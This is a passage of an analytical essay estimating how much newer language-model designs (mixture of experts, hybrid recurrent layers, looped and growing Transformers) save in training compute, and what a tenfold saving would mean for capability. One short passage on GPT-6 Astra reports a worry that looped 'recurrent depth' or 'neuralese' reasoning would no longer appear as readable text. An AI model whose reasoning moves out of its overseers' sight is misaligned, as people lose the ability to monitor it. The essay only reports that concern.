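Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. They first found the best learning rate, batch size and balance of parameters and training text for each design at each compute budget. The gain over a dense Transformer grew with compute and as each token used a smaller share of the experts. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations.

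They checked the prediction by training two larger models on the same trillion tokens, a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion. The mixture of experts used only 0.85 billion parameters for each token, so it needed about a seventh of the computation. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture of experts averaged slightly higher on the benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0. But it did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, scoring 35.7 against 48.0, which shows that models with similar loss can still differ widely on some tasks.

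Other estimates are both lower and higher than seven. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) found that to match the loss of a newer design, a dense Transformer would need 4.1 times the compute and a mixture of experts 1.22 times. The ratio of those figures implies a gain of about 3.4 for the mixture of experts over the dense Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a 2024 estimate of twenty at 10²⁰ operations. Tian and colleagues attribute such high figures partly to using the same training settings at every scale, which can leave one of the designs badly tuned, and partly to a sparser model.

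Differences in training may also explain why some earlier studies found so little benefit. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage over dense models fades beyond a certain size, but they trained every model on the same amount of text. According to Tian and colleagues, a mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more text, so a fixed dataset leaves it undertrained. A threefold to sevenfold gain at large computing budgets seems more plausible than a twofold one. The gain is in arithmetic, and higher memory use offsets part of it, since the 17.5-billion-parameter model takes up nearly three times as much memory as the dense model it was compared with.

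Multiplying the low estimates, 1.33 for the refinements and 3.4 for mixture of experts, gives a rough total gain from architecture of 4.5 times. Multiplying the high ones, 2.7 and 7, gives 19, which may be too high because separate gains tend to combine to less than their product. Spread over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, this is a gain by a factor of 1.2 to 1.45 each year. So it took most of a decade of work on architecture to produce something like the tenfold gain that Altman expects from one discovery.

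### Model recipes against data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. An experiment published in September 2026 varied the data and the model together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes, which run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, cover the architecture, the training algorithm, the starting values of the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains text from the wider web, selected by a program trained to recognise useful text.

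The experimenters combined recipes and datasets from different years and trained the resulting models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. All the models split text into tokens the same way and had the same context length. Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute, and changing the dataset helped as much as using 12 times the compute. Compounded over six years, those gains come to 1.24 times a year for recipes and 1.51 times a year for data.

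Changing the recipe and data together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year. If the two separate gains had multiplied, the rate would have been about 1.87, and the six-year total would have been 44 instead of roughly 15. The experimenters describe the effects of recipe and data as mostly independent because adding the two effects accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores needn't multiply in compute, so the separate gains are a poor guide to the total, as they were in the ablations.

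The factor of 12 for data may overstate its role in the largest models. Careful selection helps a small model a great deal because it can't absorb much, but a large model has room for mediocre text and may run out of good text if the filter is too strict. The benchmarks also favour some datasets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in English. And the 3.7 for recipes leaves out mixture of experts, since OLMo 2 is a dense model. Mixture of experts would bring recipes level with data if it added a further factor of 3.4, although the gain is probably smaller at budgets this low.

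The experimenters think the main contribution of work on models was to make larger training runs possible, and they warn against concluding that this work mattered little. As models and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips wait for data, and much of the research on models has gone into solving these problems. This is a fair objection to any compute-equivalent gain, because the measure compares two methods only at budgets where both work. It leaves out the benefit of a method that works at a budget where the other fails.

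### Rates estimated from published models

Most forecasts of AI use much faster rates than 1.57, which researchers get by comparing models that already exist. One such rate comes from the yearly trend in the scaling law that Ho and colleagues fitted to models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their formula for the effect of data on loss is

loss ∝ D^(−β) × e^(−gt),

where D is the amount of training text, t is the year, β sets how much extra text helps and g how much a later date helps. A model released one year later can therefore reach the same loss with its text reduced by a factor of e^(g/β). A similar expression covers parameters, and the two together give the saving in compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to three.

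The formula treats everyone who trains a model in a given year as equally skilled. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period it covers.

Such differences can distort the estimate, as Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If teams with efficient methods use less text, and teams with poor methods use more to compensate, extra text will seem to help less than it does. The fitted β will then be too small, and the rate of progress, g/β, will be too large. Whitfill compares the fitted β of around 0.04 with values from experiments that hold the method fixed, and his first estimate is that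 the rate is overstated about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate behind "three times a year" by nine gives 1.13 times a year.

I doubt that the whole factor of nine is an error. Ho and colleagues fitted their main formula without a loss floor, which makes both β and g smaller than in fits that include one. The figure that matters is g/β, and it changes much less than β does. But the objection shows that we can't settle much from the published models alone.

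Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter for Epoch AI, but he now guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study, his guess includes post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Other estimates are similar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts progress among the most efficient models at about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

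Ho also gives a reason to doubt his own figure of ten times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with a different form of attention, but the two designs are still much alike. The ablations provide no evidence that changes of this kind could improve efficiency a millionfold.

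### Data and reasoning training

Better data could fill much of that gap. Ho thinks the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. They also spend heavily on it, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars in 2025.

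Training on text written by a stronger model can appear to take far less compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

Training data can't explain all of the progress either. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text, where practice at exam questions would help little.

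Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning behind models such as o3, is the clearest example of a large gain without a new architecture. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition math problems), the first reasoning models did as well as conventional models with about ten times the pretraining compute. One gain of that size in a year is enough to produce Ho's tenfold yearly rate.

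The estimate applies to subjects with answers that a program can check, and it may not hold for tasks such as writing or translation. Reasoning models also generate far more text before they answer, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses the model offsets part of the saving in training. Even so, this is a measured gain of the size in Altman's bet, achieved without changing the Transformer.

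### Progress compared with what?

A yearly rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which older model researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose design never changes, while the compute for each new model grows at the historical pace of about four times a year. The efficiency of the series improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with dense Transformers.

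The 63% comes entirely from the larger budgets, which widen the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. In their calculation, a mixture of experts has a constant twofold advantage over a dense Transformer, so larger budgets don't increase it and the second figure is zero. The zero is probably too low, because Tian and colleagues found that this advantage also grows with compute. By my reading of their formula, it rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase, which would make the second figure about 15% a year, still far below 63%.

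Some of the measured progress of the past decade may therefore be the Transformer's original advantage growing with compute budgets. Forethought, a research organisation, used figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to work out what would have happened without the larger budgets. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain over the LSTM reached a factor of 21,400 at the budgets developers actually had. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have reached a factor of 155, nearly all of it from the switch to the Transformer.

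An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly rejects the usual model, in which capability equals the quality of algorithms A multiplied by training compute T. As an extreme alternative it offers

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. The appendix describes the evidence against the usual model as conclusive. That is too strong for experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the problem with the choice of baseline would exist even if the true difference in exponents were much smaller.

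For Altman's bet the relevant baseline is a current Transformer. A rate measured against the LSTM includes gains that developers already have.

### How long a tenfold gain takes

If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 / ln r years.

| What the rate covers | Rate per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining software, Ho and colleagues' rate with Whitfill's correction | 1.13 | 19 |
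| Model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24 | 10.7 |
| Recipes and data together, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Pretraining software, Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 |
| All training software, Ho's guess | 10 | 1 |

The estimate of 1.24 times a year comes closest to measuring architecture alone, although it includes changes to the training algorithm and leaves out mixture of experts. It falls within the range of 1.2 to 1.45 times a year from the ablations and the mixture-of-experts studies. At the rates in that range, a tenfold gain from one new architecture would equal six to twelve years of ordinary progress in architecture. The faster rates cover all work on training efficiency, and at those rates the same gain would equal a year or two of progress.

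A new architecture would still be worth finding despite the faster rates, because most of the improvements behind them should carry over to it. Better text and reasoning training would probably help a successor as much as they help the Transformer. Refinements to attention or to the routing of experts might not, and researchers will keep adding those to the Transformer while the search continues. Suppose someone takes five years to find a design that is ten times as efficient as today's Transformer. At 1.24 times a year, the Transformer will have improved 2.9 times by then. If none of those improvements fit the new design, it will be about 3.4 times as efficient as the improved Transformer.

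## What newer designs save in training compute

In 2026 several groups tested new designs against up-to-date Transformers. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with recurrent ones. Looped and growing models keep attention, but looped models change how often each layer runs, and growing models change when each layer joins training. In the best controlled tests, the successful designs cut training compute by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.

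### A recurrent layer that trains in parallel

Unlike the LSTM, newer recurrent layers can train on a whole text at once, and they make better use of a fixed-size memory. Several recent models use one of these layers, Gated DeltaNet.

Its memory is a grid of numbers, the matrix S. Each token supplies a key k, a value v and a query q, as it would in attention, and two further numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. The layer updates the memory and then reads from it:

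Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜ qₜ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. α scales down everything in the memory, β sets how much of the old value under this key is erased, and the last term stores the new value under the key.

Suppose the memory holds "red" under the key (1, 0) and "large" under the key (0, 1), and a token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value "blue". With α = 1 and β = ½, the bracket erases "red" and keeps "large", and the last term writes "blue" in its place under (1, 0). A later token with the query (1, 0) retrieves "blue". With β near 1, the layer reverses the sign of the old value instead of erasing it, which helps the layer track things that switch back and forth.

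An LSTM has to compute its gates one token at a time, because they depend on its previous output. Here the keys, values, α and β come from each token's own vector, so a chip can compute them for the whole text at once. Every update is also a multiplication followed by an addition, so the software can merge a long run of updates into one and process the text in large blocks.

The memory still has a fixed size. If each key has 96 numbers, at most 96 keys can be fully independent. Any further keys overlap with earlier ones and interfere with what the layer has stored. Recurrent layers therefore do badly when a model has to copy or look up an exact detail from far back in the text. Hybrid models keep some attention layers to handle this.

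### The Olmo Hybrid test

The largest controlled comparison comes from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the institute's 7-billion-parameter Transformer, Olmo 3, and replaced attention with Gated DeltaNet in three out of every four layers. Those layers had used sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of preceding text, so the baseline already needed less compute to run than a standard Transformer.

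The hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same settings as Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it reached the same score with 49% fewer. Saving a fraction s of the tokens is a gain of 1/(1 − s) times, so the gains are 1.54 times and 1.96 times. The hybrid has about 3% more parameters than Olmo 3, which slightly reduces both gains, but the two models trained at about the same speed.

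Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and behind in code (17.1 against 19.6). On LBPP, a set of programming problems kept out of Olmo 3's development, it scored 2.9 against 6.3. The gaps in code closed after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text. But for that stage the team followed the recipe of the larger Olmo 3 32B, which used lightly filtered data and merged two separate runs, so the later scores are a weaker test of the architecture than the pretraining curves.

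The important question for a tenfold gain is whether the saving grows with scale. Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each at five amounts of text. To the results for each design they fitted

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With all five constants free, the exponents of the hybrid and the Transformer were too close to tell apart. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and fitted the rest again. The only clear difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the Transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. That is a ratio of 1.13, and since 1.13 to the power 1/0.22 is about 1.8, the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring that part of the loss down to the same level. So the hybrid improves a constant. As far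 as these experiments can tell, it leaves the slope alone.

The team nevertheless projects that the savings in training tokens grow with model size, from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. These projections assume that every model is trained to a loss of 2.474. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters reached a lower loss of 2.17, so the 1.9 figure describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose training stops very early.

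The hybrid's projected savings in compute also grow with scale, although the fitted exponents alone would make them shrink. When a developer divides the budget between parameters and text in the best proportion, loss falls towards its floor as a power of compute with exponent ab/(a + b), where a and b are the fitted exponents for parameters and text. The unconstrained fits give 0.115 for the Transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid. With a smaller exponent, the hybrid can increase its lead only if its loss has a lower floor, and the data don't determine the floors precisely. At 10²² operations the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the Transformer's.

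The saving of 1.5 to 2 times is better supported, because it comes from a full-sized training run of more than 10²³ operations, about a hundred times the size of the largest runs in the looping and growth studies. The team used settings from a Transformer without tuning them for the hybrid, so the true saving could be larger.

### Running the same layers twice

A looped Transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it predicts a token. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, uses the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example. Each token's vector passes through all 22 of its layers, then returns to the first layer and passes through them again. This gives the model 44 steps of processing with the parameters of 22 layers.

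Running 22 layers twice halves the memory needed for the layers' parameters, but it saves no computation, because the chip does the same arithmetic as for 44 separate layers. The KV cache is also just as large, because the second pass produces new keys and values. So even if announcements that a looped model equals an ordinary one of twice its size are true, they aren't evidence that it takes less compute to train.

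A fair test gives the looped and the ordinary model the same amount of arithmetic. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, did this in 116 training runs. Every model processed each token through 20 layers. In the ordinary model all 20 were different. The looped models had two separate layers at each end and repeated a shared block in the middle two, four or eight times. They then asked how many ordinary parameters the repeated ones were worth, using the formula

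effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec those in the loop, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, a block that runs four times would be as good as four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra passes would add nothing.

In a looped model, r passes through the same block are worth about r^φ different blocks, and one paper measured φ = 0.46. Four passes are therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 different blocks, but take as much compute as four. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

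The looped models did worse than the ordinary model at every compute budget, and adding loops widened the gap. In a larger test at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, the model with four passes still had a loss 0.061 higher. On the curve fitted to the ordinary model, closing a gap of that size takes roughly twice the compute, so this kind of looping has a compute-equivalent gain of about one half.

The result depends on how the loop works. Schwethelm and colleagues replaced the simple connection between passes with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information and mix them. φ rose to 0.65, and the model with two passes matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. They didn't make the same change to the ordinary model, so part of that gain may not come from looping.

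### Paying back the lost parameters

With the same amount of computation, a dense looped model has fewer distinct parameters than a comparable model without loops, which may be the only reason it performs worse. A mixture of experts can get around this by adding parameters without increasing the computation per token.

*SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, tests this idea by running the middle half of a model's layers twice. In one comparison, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of length 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs the equivalent of 18 layers, so the team shortened its vectors to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, then raised the number of experts to 288 per layer to restore the lost parameters. Both models have about 3.9 billion parameters and use nearly the same computation per token. The team also changed the attention heads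 to keep the KV caches about the same size.

The team trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. These are the savings at three budgets, with the ranges covering different shares of active experts:

| Budget of the looped model | Compute saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 6.8 to 10.0% | 1.07 to 1.11 |
| 10²¹ | 14.7 to 18.0% | 1.17 to 1.22 |
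| 10²² (extrapolated) | 19.6 to 23.5% | 1.24 to 1.31 |

The scaling exponent was 0.250 for the looped design and 0.237 for the baseline, so here the gain does seem to grow, though how fast is uncertain. For the sparsest models, the 95% interval at 10²² operations runs from no saving to 51%. The looped design also had a slightly higher loss floor. The team attributes this to noise, but if the difference were real, it would eventually cancel the advantage.

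These savings are smaller than the hybrid's, but the baseline was harder to beat because it was already a mixture of experts. The looped models also did better on benchmarks than their loss would predict, so a figure based on loss may slightly understate their savings. More looping didn't help, because with three or four passes the model had to be so narrow that it lost part of the benefit.

Earlier results fit this explanation. *SMELT* cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which looped mixtures of experts had higher loss than ordinary ones with the same computation per token but more parameters.

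### Adding layers during training

The most ambitious claim for a better scaling exponent comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues at New York University and the company Q Labs. They began with looped models, but the design that did best in their main tests gets deeper during training instead of repeating parameters.

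Their largest model, for example, begins training with 8 initial layers, two cores of 9 layers each and 9 final layers. Each core has its own parameters, and a token passes through 8 + 2 × 9 + 9 = 35 layers. Partway through training, the program copies both cores and stacks the copies on top of the originals. The model grows from 5.0 to 7.4 billion parameters, and every token now passes through 8 + 4 × 9 + 9 = 53 layers. The copies diverge from the originals as training continues.

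Training uses less compute while the network is shallow. If the switch to all 53 layers happens after 70% of the tokens, which is close to the best point in tests by Chen and colleagues, the average token passes through about 40 layers, and the run uses roughly a quarter less compute than one with all 53 from the beginning. They suggest that the shallow period does little harm because networks learn simple patterns first and don't need the full depth until later.

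Their second change is a boundary operator. Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to a running vector, which gets longer as the additions pile up, so that a late layer changes it by a smaller proportion than an early one. At the boundaries between groups of layers, the operator rescales the vector to a standard size and adds back the output of the opening layers:

new vector = Norm(h) + c × e,

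where h is the running vector, e the output of the opening layers and c a fixed weight. This takes almost no extra time to compute.

They trained each design with a series of amounts of compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The growing model's gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over that range. Judging by their results, the 1.55 is roughly the product of 1.08 from a deeper and narrower shape, about 1.24 from the boundary operator and 1.16 from growth. Growth improves the training method rather than the architecture, because the finished model is a fixed 53-layer network. Without growth, the new architecture's gain at 10²⁰ operations is 1.34.

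Their results with looped models support Schwethelm and colleagues' findings more than they contradict them. A model that ran one core twice gained about 1.26 at 10²⁰ operations, but a model with the boundary operator and no loop already gained 1.25. Sharing parameters between the passes hurt performance by a small, steady amount at every budget. On fresh text, almost all of the loop's apparent benefit came from the boundary operator.

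Looping did help when text was scarce. In a separate test, every model trained on the same 100 million tokens ten times, and large models began to memorise them. Extra passes through the same layers add processing without adding parameters that can memorise text, and the best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. A looped model needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best result of a carefully tuned ordinary model. This comparison may become the more relevant one if developers run short of good text, although 100 million tokens is a tiny fraction of what they normally use.

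### Does the gain keep growing?

To check their scaling law, Chen and colleagues trained the 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.23 × 10²¹ operations, eight times the largest budget used to fit the law. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate a 1.8-fold gain in compute efficiency over a standard Transformer at this budget, and project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ operations, the scale of a modern training run.

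The researchers trained only the newer design at that size. For the 1.8 figure, they estimated the standard Transformer's compute by extending a fitted curve to more than ten times the largest compute budget used to fit it. They also assumed that both designs have the same loss floor.

Some evidence does support the mechanism, though. After each layer, the researchers converted the running vector into a prediction and noted the point from which it stayed close to the final one. At 10²⁰ operations, that point came at layer 20 in a deep standard Transformer and at layer 24 in a model of the same depth with the boundary operator, so more of the second model's layers were changing the prediction. The difference was negligible in shallow models. The operator's advantage also stopped growing when models were made wider but not deeper. These results are what one would expect if deep Transformers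 waste a larger share of their layers and the new design recovers some of them.

The model with the boundary operator needed careful tuning to show its better exponent, which disappeared when the team reused the standard Transformer's settings. Other groups could miss a similar effect if they test a new design with old settings.

Even if the projection is right, the gain grows slowly. It rises from 1.8 to 2.7 over almost four orders of magnitude, or about 11% for each tenfold increase in budget, which implies an exponent 4 or 5% higher than the Transformer's. The looped mixture of experts has a similar exponent, 5.5% higher than the Transformer's. By comparison, the Transformer's exponent was about a third higher than the LSTM's in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. At 11% per tenfold increase in budget, the projected gain would reach ten only at about 4 × 10³⁷ operations, trillions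 of times the budget of a modern run.

### Twenty times less compute than GPT-3

The abstract of the same paper reports a much larger saving. The 7.4-billion-parameter model matches GPT-3 13B, a smaller version of OpenAI's well-known 2020 model, with roughly 20 times less compute. It scores 0.3865 on CORE, an average over 22 language tests, after 1.23 × 10²¹ operations of training, while GPT-3 13B scores 0.3852 after 2.31 × 10²².

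The gain is a factor of 1.8 over a current Transformer trained on the same data and tuned just as carefully. Dividing 20 by 1.8 leaves a factor of about 11 for everything else that changed between 2020 and 2026. The new model learned from FineWeb-Edu, web text chosen for its educational value. It has newer components, such as rotary position encoding and SwiGLU, and the training algorithm Muon set most of its parameters. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which Muon saves about 40% over AdamW. The standard Transformer in their experiments also uses this data, these newer components and Muon, so it is a better baseline than GPT-3.

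Dividing 20 by 1.8 mixes two measures, since the 20 comes from test scores and the 1.8 from loss. On CORE, the growing model's projected gain over the standard Transformer is a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 for scores in the range of the GPT-3 family, which leaves a factor of 6 to 8 for the other changes. By either calculation, the other changes contributed more than the new design.

Chen and colleagues call the comparison with GPT-3 "indicative rather than a controlled comparison", and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. But a factor of 20 over six years is about what ordinary progress would produce. It works out to a factor of 1.65 a year, slightly above the 1.57 a year that the 2019–2025 experiment measured for model recipes and data together, so similar headlines could appear every year without a new discovery.

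### Whether the savings add up

Here are the main results side by side, with the budget of the new design in each case:

| Design | Baseline | Budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | Dense Transformer | 1 to 2 × 10²³ | 1.5 (loss), 2.0 (MMLU) |
| Growing model, Chen and colleagues | Dense Transformer | 10²⁰ | 1.55 |
| Growing model, Chen and colleagues | Dense Transformer, extrapolated | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 |
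| Looped mixture of experts, *SMELT* | Mixture of experts | 10²¹ | 1.17 to 1.22 |
| Dense model with four passes, Schwethelm and colleagues | Dense Transformer | 4 × 10²⁰ | About 0.5 |

A developer could in principle combine a hybrid with growth and the boundary operator, though none of these studies tested the combination. If the gains multiplied, the total would be 2.7 to 3.6 (1.5 to 2 times 1.8), or 4 to 5.4 with the 2.7 projected at 10²⁵ operations in place of the 1.8. But the older refinements to the Transformer delivered much less together than the product of their separate gains. These designs may overlap too, for example if recurrent layers and extra depth both help a model with problems that take many steps.

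The results for hybrids and growth also come from dense models. A developer who already uses a mixture of experts has a better starting point and may gain less. The small saving from the looped mixture of experts is the only one in the table measured against a mixture-of-experts baseline.

### What the leading models use

Hybrids are already in use outside research. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among recent examples, some of them from large companies that could have afforded to stay with pure attention. Hybrids are attractive partly because recurrent layers need far less memory when the model runs, so their adoption alone isn't evidence that they save training compute.

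At least one frontier model may use looping too. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Fortune (2026) covered that report, describing the method as considerably more efficient and mentioning the worry that some of the model's reasoning would no longer appear as readable text. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the architecture.

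Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to "confused reporting" in a statement that Raschka reproduces. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits what kind of recurrence the report can be describing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a much stronger kind, in which a model repeatedly feeds the output of its last layer back into the first instead of turning it into text. Many such rounds per token would make the computation far more than twice as deep as GPT-4's, unless each round used very few layers.

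The statement is compatible with a single extra pass through the same layers, but also with an ordinary stack of up to twice as many different layers. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but he credits most of its performance to better training methods and data. Published experiments partly support him. In the best-matched test of a looped mixture-of-experts model, looping saved less than a fifth of the training compute within the budgets covered. OpenAI may have a better version of looping, but Astra's scores can't show how much compute any looping saved without a matched model that lacks it.

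## What a tenfold saving would mean for capability

No design tested so far comes close to a tenfold saving in training compute. A developer who achieved that saving could use it to train a better model, but the model would probably be much less than ten times as capable, and "ten times" has no meaning on most measures of ability.

### From compute to loss, and to calendar time

With a scaling exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, reducing it by 21%. The Transformer exponent of 0.115 from the Olmo Hybrid experiments gives a 23% reduction. The floor doesn't change, so the total loss falls by a smaller percentage.

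How large the gain from ten times the compute appears depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.2, of which 1.2 is the floor. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 9%, to 1.99. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 11.1% to 13.6%, or 1.23 times. These gains multiply over a passage of 20 tokens, making the model about 60 times as likely to produce exactly the right text.

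The losses of real models differ by similar amounts. Merrill and colleagues list a loss of 2.17 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 2.02 for the 32-billion-parameter version, which took a little over four times as much compute to train.

A compute saving is easier to express as time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of fourfold to fivefold. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. A tenfold saving would therefore let a developer build today the model that more compute alone would have made possible in about a year and a half.

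The head start is longer if budgets grow more slowly. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled each year, a tenfold saving would equal more than three years of scaling.

The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 gives some sense of what one tenfold step adds to capability. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2 and took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train. After allowing for better methods, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grew by a factor of between 100,000 and a million. That is five or six tenfold steps, and Altman's discovery would be one more.

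### Three measures of capability

"Ten times as capable" makes sense only if capability is measured on a scale with a true zero, as length and weight are. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero Celsius is set by convention. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to maths tests, where getting six answers right when someone else gets four doesn't make a person 50% better at maths.

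Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. A model that scores 50% can't score ten times higher, although it could make a tenth as many errors. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that ten times the compute was associated with about 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the graduate-level science questions, and about 17 on the hardest MATH problems. The comparison covers published models up to early 2025, which differed in data and methods as well as compute, so the effect of compute alone is uncertain. The rate also couldn't last, because guessing gets 25% on a test with four options, and a model gaining 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute would gain the remaining 75 after about six increases.

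Since most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A strong model and a weak one can then share a scale even if they never took the same test.

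But the formula depends only on the difference C − D. Adding five to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving α, so the zero and the unit have to be chosen. The original paper put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, and on that scale GPT-5 scores roughly 1.4 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the ratio 1.15. Because the ratio changes with the choice of zero, neither figure measures how much better GPT-5 is.

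Differences on the index are more useful. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency improves tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, which equals 1.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase is then worth about 8 points, or 6 to 14 across Ho's range for software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so a tenfold saving would cover a bit less than half that gap.

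The index also combines every ability into one number. In the data behind the original paper, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that used images.

Of these measures, only the time horizon can be compared in multiples, because a ten-hour horizon is ten times as long as a one-hour horizon. To measure it, the evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that horizons have doubled every four to seven months, which means they grow 3.3 to 8 times a year. If that yearly growth is spread over the same 1.7 tenfold steps in effective compute, each step multiplies the horizon by 2 to 3.4.

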